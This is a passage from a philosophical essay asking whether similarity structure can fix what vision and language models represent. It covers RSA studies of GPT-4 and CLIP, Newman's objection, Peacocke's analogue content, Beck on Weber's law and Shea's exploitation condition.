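| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |

Guessing would match about one colour correctly. GPT-4's result shows that the reply to Newman can succeed, since the alignment between the human and GPT-4 ratings is nearly unique and nearly correct. GPT-3.5 matched few colours exactly but tended to pair each colour with a similar one.

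The table also shows that an RSA score is a poor guide to whether structure could identify the pairing. LAB's correlation was almost as high as GPT-4's, but the search matched only four of its colours. GPT-4 and the colour-blind participants correlated at 0.67, and the search matched only one colour.

However, a failed search doesn't show that two systems have different contents. A colour-blind person and a person with typical vision can both see that the sky is blue, even though the search can't line up their similarity structures. The method tests whether structure is enough to recover the pairing, and people share plenty of content even when structure is not enough.

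GPT-4 also did not arrive at the same structure independently of people, because it learned from text that people wrote. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that sharing a language with the participants may have contributed to the match. They included the colour spaces to check whether the models were just calculating distances from the codes, and the poor results for RGB and LAB count against that explanation. But they had only GPT-4's ratings, not its activations, and they say it remains unclear whether the model represents colours internally as people do.

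### Objects are harder to match than colours

Photographs of objects are a better test for vision models. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, ran the search on 27 types of model and 1,854 objects, with human similarities estimated from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices. With the object labels given, the models had similar scores. Image classifiers correlated with people at about 0.4, as did most models trained on images without labels or captions, and CLIP models reached about 0.5.

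Without the labels, the differences were large. The best CLIP model matched 26.2% of the objects and a few others about 20%, while some classifiers matched about 10%. Models trained on images alone did no better than chance. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps models acquire the finer distinctions people make. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of language from the effects of architecture and training data, and that the odd-one-out task may favour models trained with language because it encourages people to judge by meaning rather than appearance.

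So even the best model got about three-quarters of the objects wrong. Many of the errors were within the right broad category, since the best CLIP models assigned about half the objects to the correct one of 20 such categories, compared with about 15% by chance. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the agreement between models and people comes from broad categories.

As with the dog and the car, the best-fitting pairing the search found was often not the most accurate one. For most models trained with labels or captions, at least one of the 500 attempts correctly matched about 10% of the objects, but except in the few successful models, the best-fitting attempt matched hardly any. A researcher without labels would have chosen that attempt. The search may have missed better-fitting pairings, so we can't be sure that the fully correct pairing fits worse.

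Matching by structure alone can be easier with fewer items. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues that matched images to words for ten categories without being given any correct pairs. Checking every possible way to pair them, about 3.6 million in all, produced up to 100% accuracy. They also describe a simulation of word learning by Aho and colleagues, in which a program started with the correct images for some words and had to match two new words to two new images. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known words and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Structure is much more useful once a few pairs are known, but in this simulation those first pairs did not come from structure.

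### Rotating the colours

An irregular structure may fit another table in only one way and still fit several subject matters. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a study by Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) of language models that had learned only from text. The models' activations for colour words such as "violet" and "olive" had a modest but statistically significant correspondence with the arrangement of the colours in LAB space. This correspondence alone does not establish that the models' colour words are about colours, because the activations would correspond equally well to anything else with the same structure.

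In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) deliberately created such alternatives. They gave GPT-3, a text-only model, 63 examples of RGB codes with their names. Six were primary and secondary colours, and the rest were close to one of these, such as red. The model then had to name colours from elsewhere in the space. In a second version, they rotated all the codes by 90°, 180° or 270°, so that "red" was paired with another colour's code but the distances between codes stayed the same. In a third, they assigned the names to codes at random.

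The researchers ran a similar test with compass directions, each shown by the position of a 1 in a grid of zeros. The model might see examples of "north" and "east" and then have to name "south" and "west".

| Share of answers correct | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |

GPT-3 did almost as well with the rotated worlds as with the real one, but much worse when the names were scrambled. Patel and Pavlick take this as evidence that the model may have used the structure of the concepts it had learned from text, and wasn't just recalling codes from web pages.

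The colour result is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The scoring counted "blue" as a correct answer for "navy blue", and "blue" was among the examples. A program that repeated the name of the nearest example could do quite well in the original and rotated worlds and badly in the random one, without knowing anything about colours. The researchers report the same trends, with lower scores, when they required exact names. The compass test is more convincing because none of the correct answers appeared among the examples.

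If their interpretation is right, the experiment is evidence against the view that structure fixes content. GPT-3's learned knowledge of colour words fitted the real colours and the rotated ones about equally well. The examples in the prompt determined which code went with "red", much as the shared photographs determine the pairing in RSA. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take the result as evidence that language models meet a structural condition on representation. They also accept that structure may not be sufficient, since several networks of physical properties could share the same structure, which would then not settle which of them a state refers to.

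### Do only natural relations count?

The distances we assigned to the planets are contrived. Perhaps a state can represent only things that stand in natural relations, such as one being heavier than another or two being the same colour, rather than relations we made up to fit.

Newman anticipated this reply. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and considered requiring relations to be "real". But real relations are easy to find. Suppose we want a relation that connects one of four things to each of the other three and connects nothing else. We can name the first *a* and the others *α*, *β* and *γ*. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then connects the right things, and although it is silly, it is not fictitious.

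Russell would therefore have had to require that the relation be important. Newman argued that he could not, because we would have to compare the importance of relations while knowing only what they connected. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* reports that most philosophers, including Russell himself, have regarded appealing to importance as fatal. It suggests giving priority to the structure that emerges first as we collect observations, over any later constructed from it. That might help scientists choose between theories, but what a network's state represents surely doesn't depend on the order in which researchers discovered things.

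We have one advantage over Russell, which is that we can study leopards and planets independently of the network. We can therefore reject contrived relations without appealing to anything mysterious. I think this defeats the extreme version of Newman's objection, on which a state could represent anything at all. But the natural relations that remain can share a structure. For example, rods of 1, 2 and 4 metres differ from one another in the same proportions as weights of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms.

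We could also require the relation to be causally relevant, that is, to help produce the network's responses. This would exclude the objects' weights if the network responds only to how long things look. But a network given photographs of bananas responds to the colours of the pixels, which depend on the colour of the skin, which in turn depends on how ripe the banana is. Greener bananas are less ripe, so pixel colour, skin colour and ripeness could all produce much the same order of similarities. All three are also natural and causally relevant.

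Williams identifies the same problem for language models. A model's activations may correspond to relations among colours only because those relations correspond to how people use colour words, and the pattern of word use may be what explains the model's success. Something has to determine which of these structures the model represents. Training, causal history and how a system uses its states are candidates, but none of them is a fact about similarity structure.

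### What a unique pairing leaves open

Suppose a search paired each of a person's colour states with one of a model's states, and no other pairing fitted nearly as well. This would be good evidence that the two structures had a common source, since unrelated systems would hardly ever align so closely. It would be much weaker evidence that the model's states represent colour rather than something else with nearly the same similarity structure, because we would expect the same alignment in either case.

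If we reinterpreted both systems so that each state represented the colour to which one of Patel and Pavlick's rotations moves its original colour, the distances between states and the pairing would stay the same. The two systems would still share contents, but these would differ from the original ones.

We can also reinterpret only the model's states. The person's states might represent the colours of patches on a screen, while GPT-4's represent hex codes, or the ratings people would give them. If these three domains have nearly the same structure, the search would find the same pairing of 85 colours whether or not GPT-4 represented colours.

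## What is analogue content, and could a vision model have it?

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that we perceive lengths, durations and other magnitudes, and that the magnitudes themselves help determine what our perceptions represent. His account would therefore connect a state to one subject matter rather than another with the same structure, which a table of similarities can't do. He introduced the account in "Analogue Content" (1986) and developed it in later work, up to *The Primacy of Metaphysics* (2019). He had human and animal perceivers in mind, so applying the account to vision models is an inference from what he says.

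### Seeing a length without units

Someone who looks at a bookshelf sees how long it is, but not in centimetres or any other unit. As Peacocke (2014) argues in *Magnitudes*, the same is true of weight, duration and action. In a dark room, a person can reach up for a light cord at a familiar height without thinking of that height as a number. Some experts can tell by looking that an edge is about 10 cm long. On Peacocke's view, they see the same length as everyone else and can also identify it as 10 cm.

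Peacocke's explanation is that lengths in the world don't involve units either. A flagpole casts a shadow of a certain length because the pole has a certain height. Filing down the standard metre rod in Paris would not change the shadow's length. Peacocke concludes that magnitudes are real and explain events, while units are only a way of describing magnitudes. When the height of the pole causes someone to see that height, there is no unit for the perception to include.

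Magnitudes without units still have exact ratios. Peacocke borrows a definition from the logician Dana Scott:

x : y = z : w if and only if, for all whole numbers m and n, m·x < n·y exactly when m·z < n·w

Here m·x means m copies of x added together, such as m rods laid end to end. The ratios 4:7 and 5:8 differ because thirteen 4s total less than eight 7s (52 against 56), while thirteen 5s total more than eight 8s (65 against 64). Magnitudes of different kinds can have the same ratio, as one metre is to half a metre as 30 seconds are to 15 seconds. A set of ratios therefore doesn't determine whether the magnitudes are lengths or durations, which is a small instance of Newman's objection.

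Peacocke calls the most basic kind of perceptual content "scenario content". A scenario is a way of filling in the space around the perceiver, with surfaces, colours and textures at particular distances and in particular directions. An experience with this content is accurate if the space is filled in that way. If a door looks two metres away but is three metres away, the experience is inaccurate, whether or not the person knows what a metre is.

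In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, Peacocke (2001) argues that the content of a perception also includes how the person perceives the thing. His example, from the physicist Ernst Mach, is a shape that can look like a square or like a regular diamond. An ordinary image classifier produces the same activations each time it processes the same image, so if a person sees the image as a square at one time and as a diamond at another, the classifier's response can't match both perceptions.

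### Perceiving more than we can recognise

Most people can see at a glance that a card has three strokes on it. If the card has 29 strokes, they have to count them, and wouldn't notice just by looking if someone replaced it with a card with 28. Jacob Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, reports that Peacocke's 2019 book uses this difference to define analogue content. A perception has digital content if it enables the perceiver to recognise what is there by perception alone, and analogue content if it doesn't. Perceptions of length, angle and duration are analogue by this definition, because we perceive particular magnitudes but can't recognise exactly those magnitudes again.

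Someone can perceive a specific number of things without being able to recognise the number. Peacocke's *Distinguishing the specific from the recognitional and the canonical* (2021) describes this as perceiving the things as "that many", and counts the perception as specific. Similarly, a listener without absolute pitch can tell a tone from many others when comparing them, without being able to recognise which tone it is.

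Some philosophers, including John McDowell and Bill Brewer, think all perceptual content consists of concepts, the components of beliefs and judgments. They could try to capture the fine detail of a perceived shape with the thought "that shape". Peacocke replies that thinking "that shape" requires the general concept of shape, whereas seeing a shape does not. He also holds that creatures with few or no concepts can share some of our perceptual content. If so, a vision model wouldn't need concepts to share it either.

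Kelly (2001), in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience*, agrees with Peacocke's conclusion but thinks that his arguments overemphasise how fine-grained perception is. For vision models, fine grain is not enough. Changing one pixel of a photograph will usually change a network's activations slightly, but this does not show that the network perceives shapes.

### How gradual is the loss of recognition?

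Beck objects that recognition comes in degrees. Someone might correctly identify seven strokes on 85% of trials, or 75%, or 51%. Peacocke's definition requires a cutoff, and any cutoff seems arbitrary. Psychologists also have to choose a success rate, such as 75%, to define a "just noticeable difference", although the term suggests a natural boundary. In theory, even a baby would do better than chance at telling 10,001 dots from 10,000, but showing this would take an enormous number of trials.

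Beck's solution is to ask how recognition changes as the magnitude changes:

| Pattern | Example | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Nine strokes are a little harder to recognise than eight, and eight than seven | Analogue |
| Static | People recognise one, two and three strokes about equally well | Digital |
| Sudden | Two colours on either side of the boundary between red and orange are much easier to tell apart than two reds whose wavelengths differ by the same amount | Digital |

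Seeing seven strokes then has analogue content however often people get the number right, because their accuracy declines gradually around seven.

One could object that Beck also needs an arbitrary cutoff, since some changes are more gradual than others. He answers that human abilities happen to fall into distinct clusters. This defence is reasonable for people, but it depends on facts about human psychology. A vision model's abilities may not fall into the same clusters, so its line between analogue and digital content could be much less clear.

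Beck also suggests how gradual loss of recognition could be reflected in the content itself. Following a remark in Peacocke's earlier work, he represents a perception's content by a set of scenarios. For seven strokes, the set might include scenarios with five to nine strokes, and the perception would be accurate if any of them were correct. For 27 strokes, the set might run from 20 to 34. If someone looks at eight strokes and has the perception typical of seven, that perception is accurate on Beck's proposal, but it would be slightly inaccurate if its content were exactly seven.

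### The argument from Weber's law

Analogue content concerns what a perception represents and which abilities go with it. Whether the state that carries the content is analogue is a separate question. Beck sorts the many definitions of "analogue" into three groups:

- Continuous: between any two values of the representation there is always a third.
- Practical: nobody can read or copy the representation with perfect precision, as when someone records a child's height by marking a rope.
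- Mirroring: the representation has a magnitude that rises and falls with the magnitude it represents.

An hour hand that moves in small jumps mirrors the time, even though its movement isn't continuous. Beck uses a version of the practical definition for contents and the mirroring definition for vehicles. An analogue vehicle in the mirroring sense doesn't have to resemble a picture. In *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, Maley distinguishes analogue representations whose parts are also representations from those whose parts are not. Half of a drawn line can represent half of a road, but a firing rate has no part that represents half of the line someone is looking at.

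Beck cites Weber's law as evidence that the brain has analogue vehicles. According to this law, our ability to tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio, so a 4-inch line is as easy to tell from a 5-inch line as a 40-inch line is from a 50-inch line. The law also holds for brightness, loudness, weight, duration and numbers above three.

Suppose the brain represents length by the firing rate of some neurons, and the rate varies a little from one occasion to the next. A 40-inch line usually produces 40 spikes per second, but sometimes 39 or 41, and occasionally 38 or 42. The brain will then often confuse a 40-inch line with a 39-inch line, but hardly ever with a 20-inch line.

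The table shows this for rates whose standard deviation is 10% of their average, assuming that the person picks whichever line produces the higher rate.

| Lines | Average difference in rate | Standard deviation of the difference | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 inches | 1 | 0.64 | 94% |
| 40 and 50 inches | 10 | 6.4 | 94% |
| 40 and 41 inches | 1 | 5.7 | 57% |

Now suppose the brain used binary digits instead. It would represent 40 inches as 101000, 39 inches as 100111 and 32 inches as 100000. If noise flipped digits at random, turning 40 into 39 would take four flips, but turning 40 into 32 would take only one. People would confuse a 40-inch line with a 32-inch line more often than with a 39-inch line, but they don't.

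Beck accepts that this is not a proof, because a digital code could also produce Weber's law if the noise had the right pattern. But the analogue explanation needs an assumption about noise too. If the firing rate were proportional to length, and its standard deviation were one spike per second at every length, 40 and 41 inches would be as easy to tell apart as 4 and 5, contrary to Weber's law. As Beck notes, either the noise must grow in proportion to the magnitude, or the firing rate must follow the logarithm of the magnitude with constant noise. An analogue vehicle by itself therefore explains why we confuse similar lengths more than very different ones, but not why our ability to tell them apart depends on their ratio.

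Beck concludes that perception has analogue content partly because it has analogue vehicles. Peacocke also expects the two to go together. In a passage from his 2019 book, quoted by Marshall (2023) in *Extensive Magnitudes*, he says that when one magnitude represents another, closeness among the representing values should correspond to closeness among the things they represent. This is very near to Shepard's second-order isomorphism. But Peacocke expects the correspondence once a system represents magnitudes, which doesn't imply that every such correspondence is a representation.

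### Two spaces with the same structure

Imagine two spaces that are alike except that all the distances in one are twice those in the other. Peacocke points out that both satisfy David Hilbert's axioms of geometry. Those axioms specify when two segments are equally long, but not how long either is. So if our perceptions represent particular distances, the structure the axioms describe can't determine which distances they are.

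Peacocke answers that a distance also has effects. It helps determine the forces between objects, for example, and it causes people to perceive it. He holds that a perception can represent a magnitude only if, in central cases and when the perceiver is functioning properly, that magnitude explains perceptions of this kind. The qualification leaves room for illusions, in which someone sees a length that isn't there.

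Brad Thompson and David Chalmers deny that experience represents magnitudes in this way. Suppose that everything, including your own body, doubled in size overnight. Everything would presumably look the same to you the next morning and 30 years later. They infer that matching experiences before and after the doubling represent only what they have in common, which excludes any particular length.

Peacocke replies that such a doubling is impossible under the actual laws of nature. Signals in the doubled brain would have twice as far to travel and would arrive late, and the ratio of mass to volume would change in some neurons, so the person's experience would gradually change. He allows for a separate world that has always been twice as large, with different laws or different brains. People there would represent the larger distances, and someone who wanted to touch an object that looked two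 metres away would move two metres towards it.

This reply is more convincing about content than about what experience is like. Perhaps seeing two metres in the larger world feels like seeing one metre in ours. The two experiences could still have different accuracy conditions, and people in each world would act on the distances their experiences represent.

Peacocke's realism about magnitudes is also controversial. Marshall describes an argument by Geoff Lee that we can reduce higher-level magnitudes to more fundamental physical ones, and an argument by Zee Perry that realism leaves some facts about mass unexplained. Much of Peacocke's account of content could remain true if Lee is right, as long as a thing's length could still explain why someone perceives that length.

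Another difficulty comes from Weber's law, which Ori Beck and Weksler use in *Weber's law as a challenge to inheritance* to argue against the view that the external things someone experiences determine what the experience is like. If the apparent difference between two experiences depended only on how much the things differ, we might expect an extra inch to make as much difference to how a 40-inch line looks as to how a 4-inch line looks. Weber's law suggests that it makes less difference to the longer line. So even if magnitudes determine what we perceive, the similarity structure of our experiences may also depend on how our senses work.

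### Sensitivity and constancy

A system can respond to a magnitude without representing it. As a person walks away from a door, its image on the retina shrinks and many cells in the visual system respond to the change, but the person still sees the door as the same size.

Peacocke says that perceptual representation takes more than causal sensitivity, and cites the philosopher Tyler Burge's proposal that, in cases such as the perception of space, it also involves constancies. These are abilities to perceive a property as the same under different conditions. For example, a perceiver with size constancy can see that a door has the same height from two metres away and from ten.

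Constancy could help settle whether a network's response to bananas represents pixel colour, skin colour or ripeness, which similarity structure left open. Suppose the network's state stays the same when a banana moves from sunlight to lamplight, even though the pixels change, but changes when someone paints the banana. This would be good evidence that the state tracks skin colour rather than pixel colour. It wouldn't rule out ripeness, because the network might use skin colour as a sign of ripeness and misrepresent the painted banana's ripeness.

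### Could a vision model have analogue vehicles?

Because activations are vehicles, a high RSA score is evidence mainly about whether the model has analogue vehicles. For example, a researcher could show a network lines of different lengths and compare the distances between its activations with the differences in length. If the activations lay along a path in order of length, position on the path would be a magnitude that increases with length.

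A 2021 study in *Nature Communications* by Georgin Jacob, S. P. Arun and colleagues tested networks for well-known perceptual effects by expressing each effect as a comparison of distances between activations. Networks trained to recognise objects showed Weber's law, which here means that activations for lines of 4 and 5 inches should be about as far apart as those for lines of 40 and 50 inches. A layer whose activations followed the logarithm of length would satisfy this, since the distance would be proportional to log(5/4) in both cases.

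The result is an exception to Bowers and colleagues' complaint that networks account for almost no findings in psychology. It also suggests that the networks had something like analogue vehicles for these magnitudes. This evidence is in one way more direct than Beck's evidence about people, because researchers can measure a network's activations, whereas Beck had to infer the vehicles from people's mistakes.

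The evidence about recognition is weaker. How often people confuse two lengths follows Weber's law, but an ordinary classifier has no random noise when it processes an image, so a separate program could in principle use any difference in its activations, however small, to tell two lines apart without error. A classifier trained to label photographs also has no outputs for lengths or numbers of strokes. To apply Beck's test, researchers would have to train the model to report the number of strokes in an image, then check whether its accuracy falls gradually, stays level or drops suddenly as the number grows. Failing to recognise 29 strokes is not enough for analogue content, because a system with no content at all would fail too.

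A computer stores a network's activations as binary digits, but that doesn't by itself rule out analogue vehicles, because the network's calculations depend on the values those digits encode. If a unit's activation doubles, so does its contribution to the weighted sums in the next layer. The stored digits do resemble Beck's digital code, and flipping a single digit could change a value drastically.

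Peacocke's distinction between genuine magnitudes and merely defined quantities supports looking at activation values. For any continent, we could add up the heights in metres of the highest mountain in each country and divide by the number of cars on the continent. The result would be a definite number, but it would explain nothing. An activation value, by contrast, helps to explain what later units do. The distance a researcher calculates between two activation patterns may be more like the number for the continent, unless something in the network responds to that distance.

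### Could it have analogue content?

The 2021 study also found that the trained networks did not show human-like 3D shape processing, surface invariance or effects of occlusion, in which one object hides part of another. Surface invariance involves separating a pattern from the shape of the surface it is on, such as the stripes on a vase from the vase's curve. All three effects depend on treating a flat image as a view of solid objects, as does seeing the real sizes of things. They are not tests of size constancy, but their absence makes it less likely that these networks had it. Because the networks were image classifiers, the result is poor evidence about models from 2025 and 2026, which may have learned from video or depth measurements.

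A direct test of size constancy needs objects at different distances. In a simple camera, an object of height *h* at distance *z* produces an image whose height is proportional to *h*/*z*. Suppose that researchers photograph three upright rods, with a tiled floor to show how far away each one is:

| Rod | Real length | Distance from the camera | Length in the image (*h*/*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | 2 m | 0.5 |
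| B | 2 m | 4 m | 0.5 |
| C | 1 m | 4 m | 0.25 |

A system that represents length in the image will group A with B. A system with size constancy will group A with C and keep B apart. A system that ignores size will group all three together, so treating A and C alike is not sufficient for constancy. Object classifiers may well ignore size to some extent, because an object's category doesn't change with its distance.

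If all the rods were the same distance away, their lengths in the image would be exactly proportional to their real lengths. The two lengths would then be second-order confounds. A model that represented only lengths in the image would have exactly the same similarity structure as a person who saw the real lengths, even though the contents differed.

The doubled space raises a further problem, because a camera can't detect the doubling. If every object in a scene were twice as large and twice as far away, each object's *h*/*z* would be unchanged, and so would the photograph, apart from clues such as blur. This is why a good model village can look real in a picture. A network that receives only the photograph can't respond differently to the two scenes, though it could still represent ratios within a scene, such as one rod being twice as long as another.

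A network might estimate absolute size from familiar objects, since bananas are usually about 20 cm long. But Peacocke requires the length of the particular banana in the photograph to explain the answer, and it would not if the network gave 20 cm for every banana. A vision-language model asked for a length in centimetres could likewise sometimes give the right number from the usual size of such objects, without representing this one's length at all. To answer from the object's own length, the model, like Peacocke's expert, would need both to represent that length and to be able to put it into units.

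People face the same ambiguity when they look at photographs, and most comparisons of people with models use them. Since RSA ignores uniform scaling, a model that represented every rod as twice as long as a person did would still match the person perfectly, even though at least one of them would be wrong about each rod's length.

A vision model might still have analogue content. A system with two cameras a known distance apart can calculate how far away things are, and therefore how large they are. If the real length of a rod explained the system's state across changes of distance, angle and lighting, the system would meet the conditions Peacocke and Burge set out, at least for length. It wouldn't have to be conscious, because Peacocke also attributes contents about magnitudes to the unconscious computations behind human perception.

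A vision system's actions could provide evidence of the scale at which it represents distance. In Peacocke's larger world, people move two metres to touch what looks two metres away. A classifier that only labels photographs does nothing that depends on whether a rod is one metre away or two. But a robot that used its cameras to guide its arm, and represented every distance as half what it is, would keep reaching only halfway to things.

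## Must a system use its similarity structure for that structure to carry content?

Most philosophers who think similarity structure can carry content agree that the system has to use it. The robot that reaches only halfway to things illustrates why, because its failures depend on the scale at which it represents distance, and its similarity structure doesn't determine that scale. On this view, a correspondence between a system's states and the world gives those states content only if it helps explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. This requirement excludes nearly all the contrived correspondences behind Newman's objection. It also means that RSA alone can't establish that a model's similarity structure carries content, because RSA measures the structure without testing whether the model uses it.

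### A map and its user

In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto quote a 2004 definition of structural resemblance by the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. One system structurally resembles another if the physical relations among its parts "preserve some aspects of the relational organization" of the other's parts. A street map of Sydney resembles the city in this way because the distances between its symbols correspond to the distances between buildings. The two sets of relations can differ in kind. In a mercury thermometer, for example, differences in the mercury's height correspond to differences in temperature.

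This definition is less demanding than Shepard's strict second-order isomorphism, which requires the order of all the differences to match. Like Shepard's, it does not determine what the map represents, since a part of New York with the same layout would satisfy it equally well.

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, list four conditions that the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski sets for something to be a structural representation. A visitor walking around Sydney with a map meets all of them:

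1. **Structural similarity:** the map's layout resembles the city's.
2. **Action guidance:** because of this resemblance, the map can guide what she does in the city.
3. **Decouplability:** the map can guide her even when she is out of contact with the places on it, for instance when she plans her walk the night before.
4. **Error detection:** she can find out that the map is wrong, as when she reaches a building site where it shows a street.

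Mamak and Miłkowski reject a strong reading of the third condition because a state can represent something while still in contact with it. This seems right for vision, since when people see a door, there is usually one in front of them.

Nicholas Shea's account makes the second condition more precise. It starts from a structural correspondence, which Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, defines using a function f that maps each internal state onto a thing in the world. For any two states vᵢ and vⱼ,

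V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Here V is a relation between states and H is a relation between things. On a map with a scale of 1:10,000, V could be "less than 1 cm apart" and H "less than 100 m apart".

For the system to exploit this correspondence, something in it must respond to V. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Someone could map these differences onto differences among things in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. The correspondence between V and H must also help explain the system's success. Williams points out in his paper on language models that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to correspond to distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between patterns, their correspondence to the asteroids would not help explain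 how the frog catches flies.

The visitor exploits the map's correspondence with Sydney. She chooses a route by comparing distances on the map, and the route is short because those distances match the ones in Sydney. The map also resembles part of New York, but that resemblance doesn't help explain her walk.

We can't judge a frog's success by its intentions, because it has none, so Shea looks at the history of its behaviour. An outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind made the behaviour persist, through natural selection, the animal's own survival or learning from feedback. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit persists because those things have usually been flies, or at least nutritious, so a frog that catches a plastic pellet has failed.

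The best-known biological example comes from the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" fires most when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so relations between cells correspond to distances between places. In several models of route planning, the rat activates this network without moving and uses the relations to find the shortest way to its goal. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto doubt that the evidence supports this. In a 2007 experiment, rats paused at a junction while the cells for one route fired in sequence, followed by those for the other. This looks like planning, but the experimenters acknowledged that planning would also require some mechanism to evaluate the routes, and it remains unclear where or how this evaluation happens.

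### Using states without using the relations between them

Artiga distinguishes using a set of states from using the relations between them. Someone could use a map of Europe just as a list of cities, with one dot for each. But they would need the distances and connections between the dots to travel from Paris to Berlin.

Many biological sensors resemble the list. Artiga describes a simplified cell in a cricket's ear that detects the ultrasound of hunting bats, and supposes that it fires 50 times as fast when it detects ultrasound as when it does not. If it fired 100 times as fast instead, and still switched on and off at the right moments, the cricket would escape just as often. The cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them. The same may be true of a light receptor whose firing rate follows brightness. Each rate needs to go with one brightness and have the right effects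 on later cells, whatever the relations among the rates.

The brain may not use a layout even if it looks like a map. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. This arrangement may only save energy, by shortening the connections between cells that work together. If so, moving some of the cells while preserving their connections would leave vision unchanged.

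Other visual systems do use a difference between two states. Bees and several other animals find their way back to food by comparing what they see with a stored snapshot of the view from the food source and moving to reduce the difference. The size of this difference corresponds to the distance from the food, and the animal would find less food if the correspondence failed.

### Does a classifier use the distances between its activations?

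The last step of an ordinary image classifier is simple enough to analyse. It calculates a score for each category *c* from the activations *x* in the last hidden layer,

s_c = w_c · x + b_c

and gives the label with the highest score. With two categories, the answer depends only on which side of a boundary *x* falls.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the network answers "animal" whenever the first unit's activation is higher than the second's. The table shows two possible sets of activations.

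| Image | Original activations | Altered activations | Answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | (4, 1) | (9, 1) | Animal |
| Tiger | (4, 2) | (4, 3) | Animal |
| Teapot | (1, 4) | (3, 4) | Not an animal |

Before the change, the tiger is 1.0 from the leopard and 3.6 from the teapot. After the change, it is 5.4 from the leopard and 1.4 from the teapot. RSA would find two quite different similarity structures, but the network gives the same answers in both cases.

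Classifiers usually also give a probability for each label, which depends on how far an image's activations are from the boundary, whereas RSA measures the distance between the activations for two images. An ordinary classifier processes one photograph at a time, so its activations for the leopard and the tiger are never present together, and no unit can respond directly to the distance between them. By Shea's standard, then, the classifier does not seem to exploit the distances that RSA measures.

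One could reply that these distances matter indirectly. A classifier probably labels a new photograph of a leopard correctly because the photograph produces activations close to those for the leopard photographs it was trained on. Closeness then helps explain the classifier's success, even though nothing in the network measures distance.

This explanation is reasonable, but it covers only a small part of the similarity structure. It requires leopards to be close to other leopards, but it doesn't require them to be closer to tigers than to teapots. In Townsend's first set of face photographs, about nine-tenths of the pairs showed two different people. Most of an RSA score can therefore depend on distances that the classifier may not need.

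A classifier also does poorly on Gładziejewski's last two conditions. Its activations normally depend on the current image, so it can't use them to plan for absent objects. During training, comparison with the correct labels reveals its mistakes, but afterwards it can't detect when an answer is wrong. A robot that could see that its arm had missed a cup would come closer to meeting the error-detection condition.

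Some artificial vision systems do use distances. A phone that recognises its owner's face can compare the activations for the camera image with stored ones, and unlock if the distance is small enough. CLIP can label a photograph by choosing the caption whose representation is most similar to the photograph's, although this uses similarities between images and captions, not between images. The same image-processing network could be part of a classifier or a face-recognition system. Its RSA score would be the same in both, but only the face-recognition system would use the distances between images.

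### Changing the structure to see what happens

Artiga describes a test for whether a system exploits a correspondence. If strengthening the correspondence makes the system more successful and weakening it makes the system less successful, this is evidence that the system exploits it. He notes that researchers who claim that neural networks exploit structural correspondences still have to provide this kind of evidence.

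In a vision model, researchers could alter the activations in a layer and let the later layers run as usual. One option is to shift them along a direction *u*, such as one that separates animals from other things:

x′ = x + αu

In the example, adding 4 to the teapot's first activation gives (5, 4), and the network calls it an animal. Another option is to remove the direction altogether. If *u* has length 1, this means calculating

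x′ = x − (x · u)u

Removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 puts the leopard and the teapot at the same point, (2.5, 2.5), so the network can no longer tell them apart.

These two tests show whether later steps respond to a direction, but not whether they use distances between images. Either change can have its effect just by moving images to or across a boundary. To test distances, researchers have to change them while keeping every image on the same side of every boundary, as in the table. If the model does its task equally well afterwards, it wasn't relying on the distances that changed.

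The 2023 finding about CKA comes close to this test, because it shows that measured similarity can change greatly while what a network computes stays almost the same. But a single overall score can change greatly when the representations of only some images move, so the finding does not show that none of the distances mattered.

In the most relevant recent experiment on vision models, published in 2025, Muttenthaler's group retrained networks so that their similarities matched human ones more closely. This usually made the networks better at classifying images from a single labelled example. Distances should matter a lot in this task, since one example per category provides little information about where the boundaries should be.

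These results suggest that a more human-like arrangement is useful, but they are weaker evidence that the original networks used their own arrangement. Retraining may also have added information or moved the boundaries. A better experiment would retrain another copy of each network to follow a different similarity structure, such as similarity of texture, and compare the two retrained copies.

### The closest worked-out case

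Williams proposes a comparison like this for language models. A model's activations may correspond both to relations in the world, such as which city is the capital of which country, and to statistics about which words appear together. These usually agree, but "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could therefore adjust the activations to strengthen one correspondence at a time. The correspondence that improves the model's performance more when strengthened is the better candidate for the one the model uses.

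Williams discusses two experiments that give partial evidence that a system uses its similarity structure. In the first, Merullo and colleagues found that a language model answers questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to its activations. Adding the vector turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and when they added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing". It often only raised the capital's rank among the possible answers, and it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model calculates this vector by comparing France with Paris. If so, the model responds to a relation between activations, not just to each activation separately.

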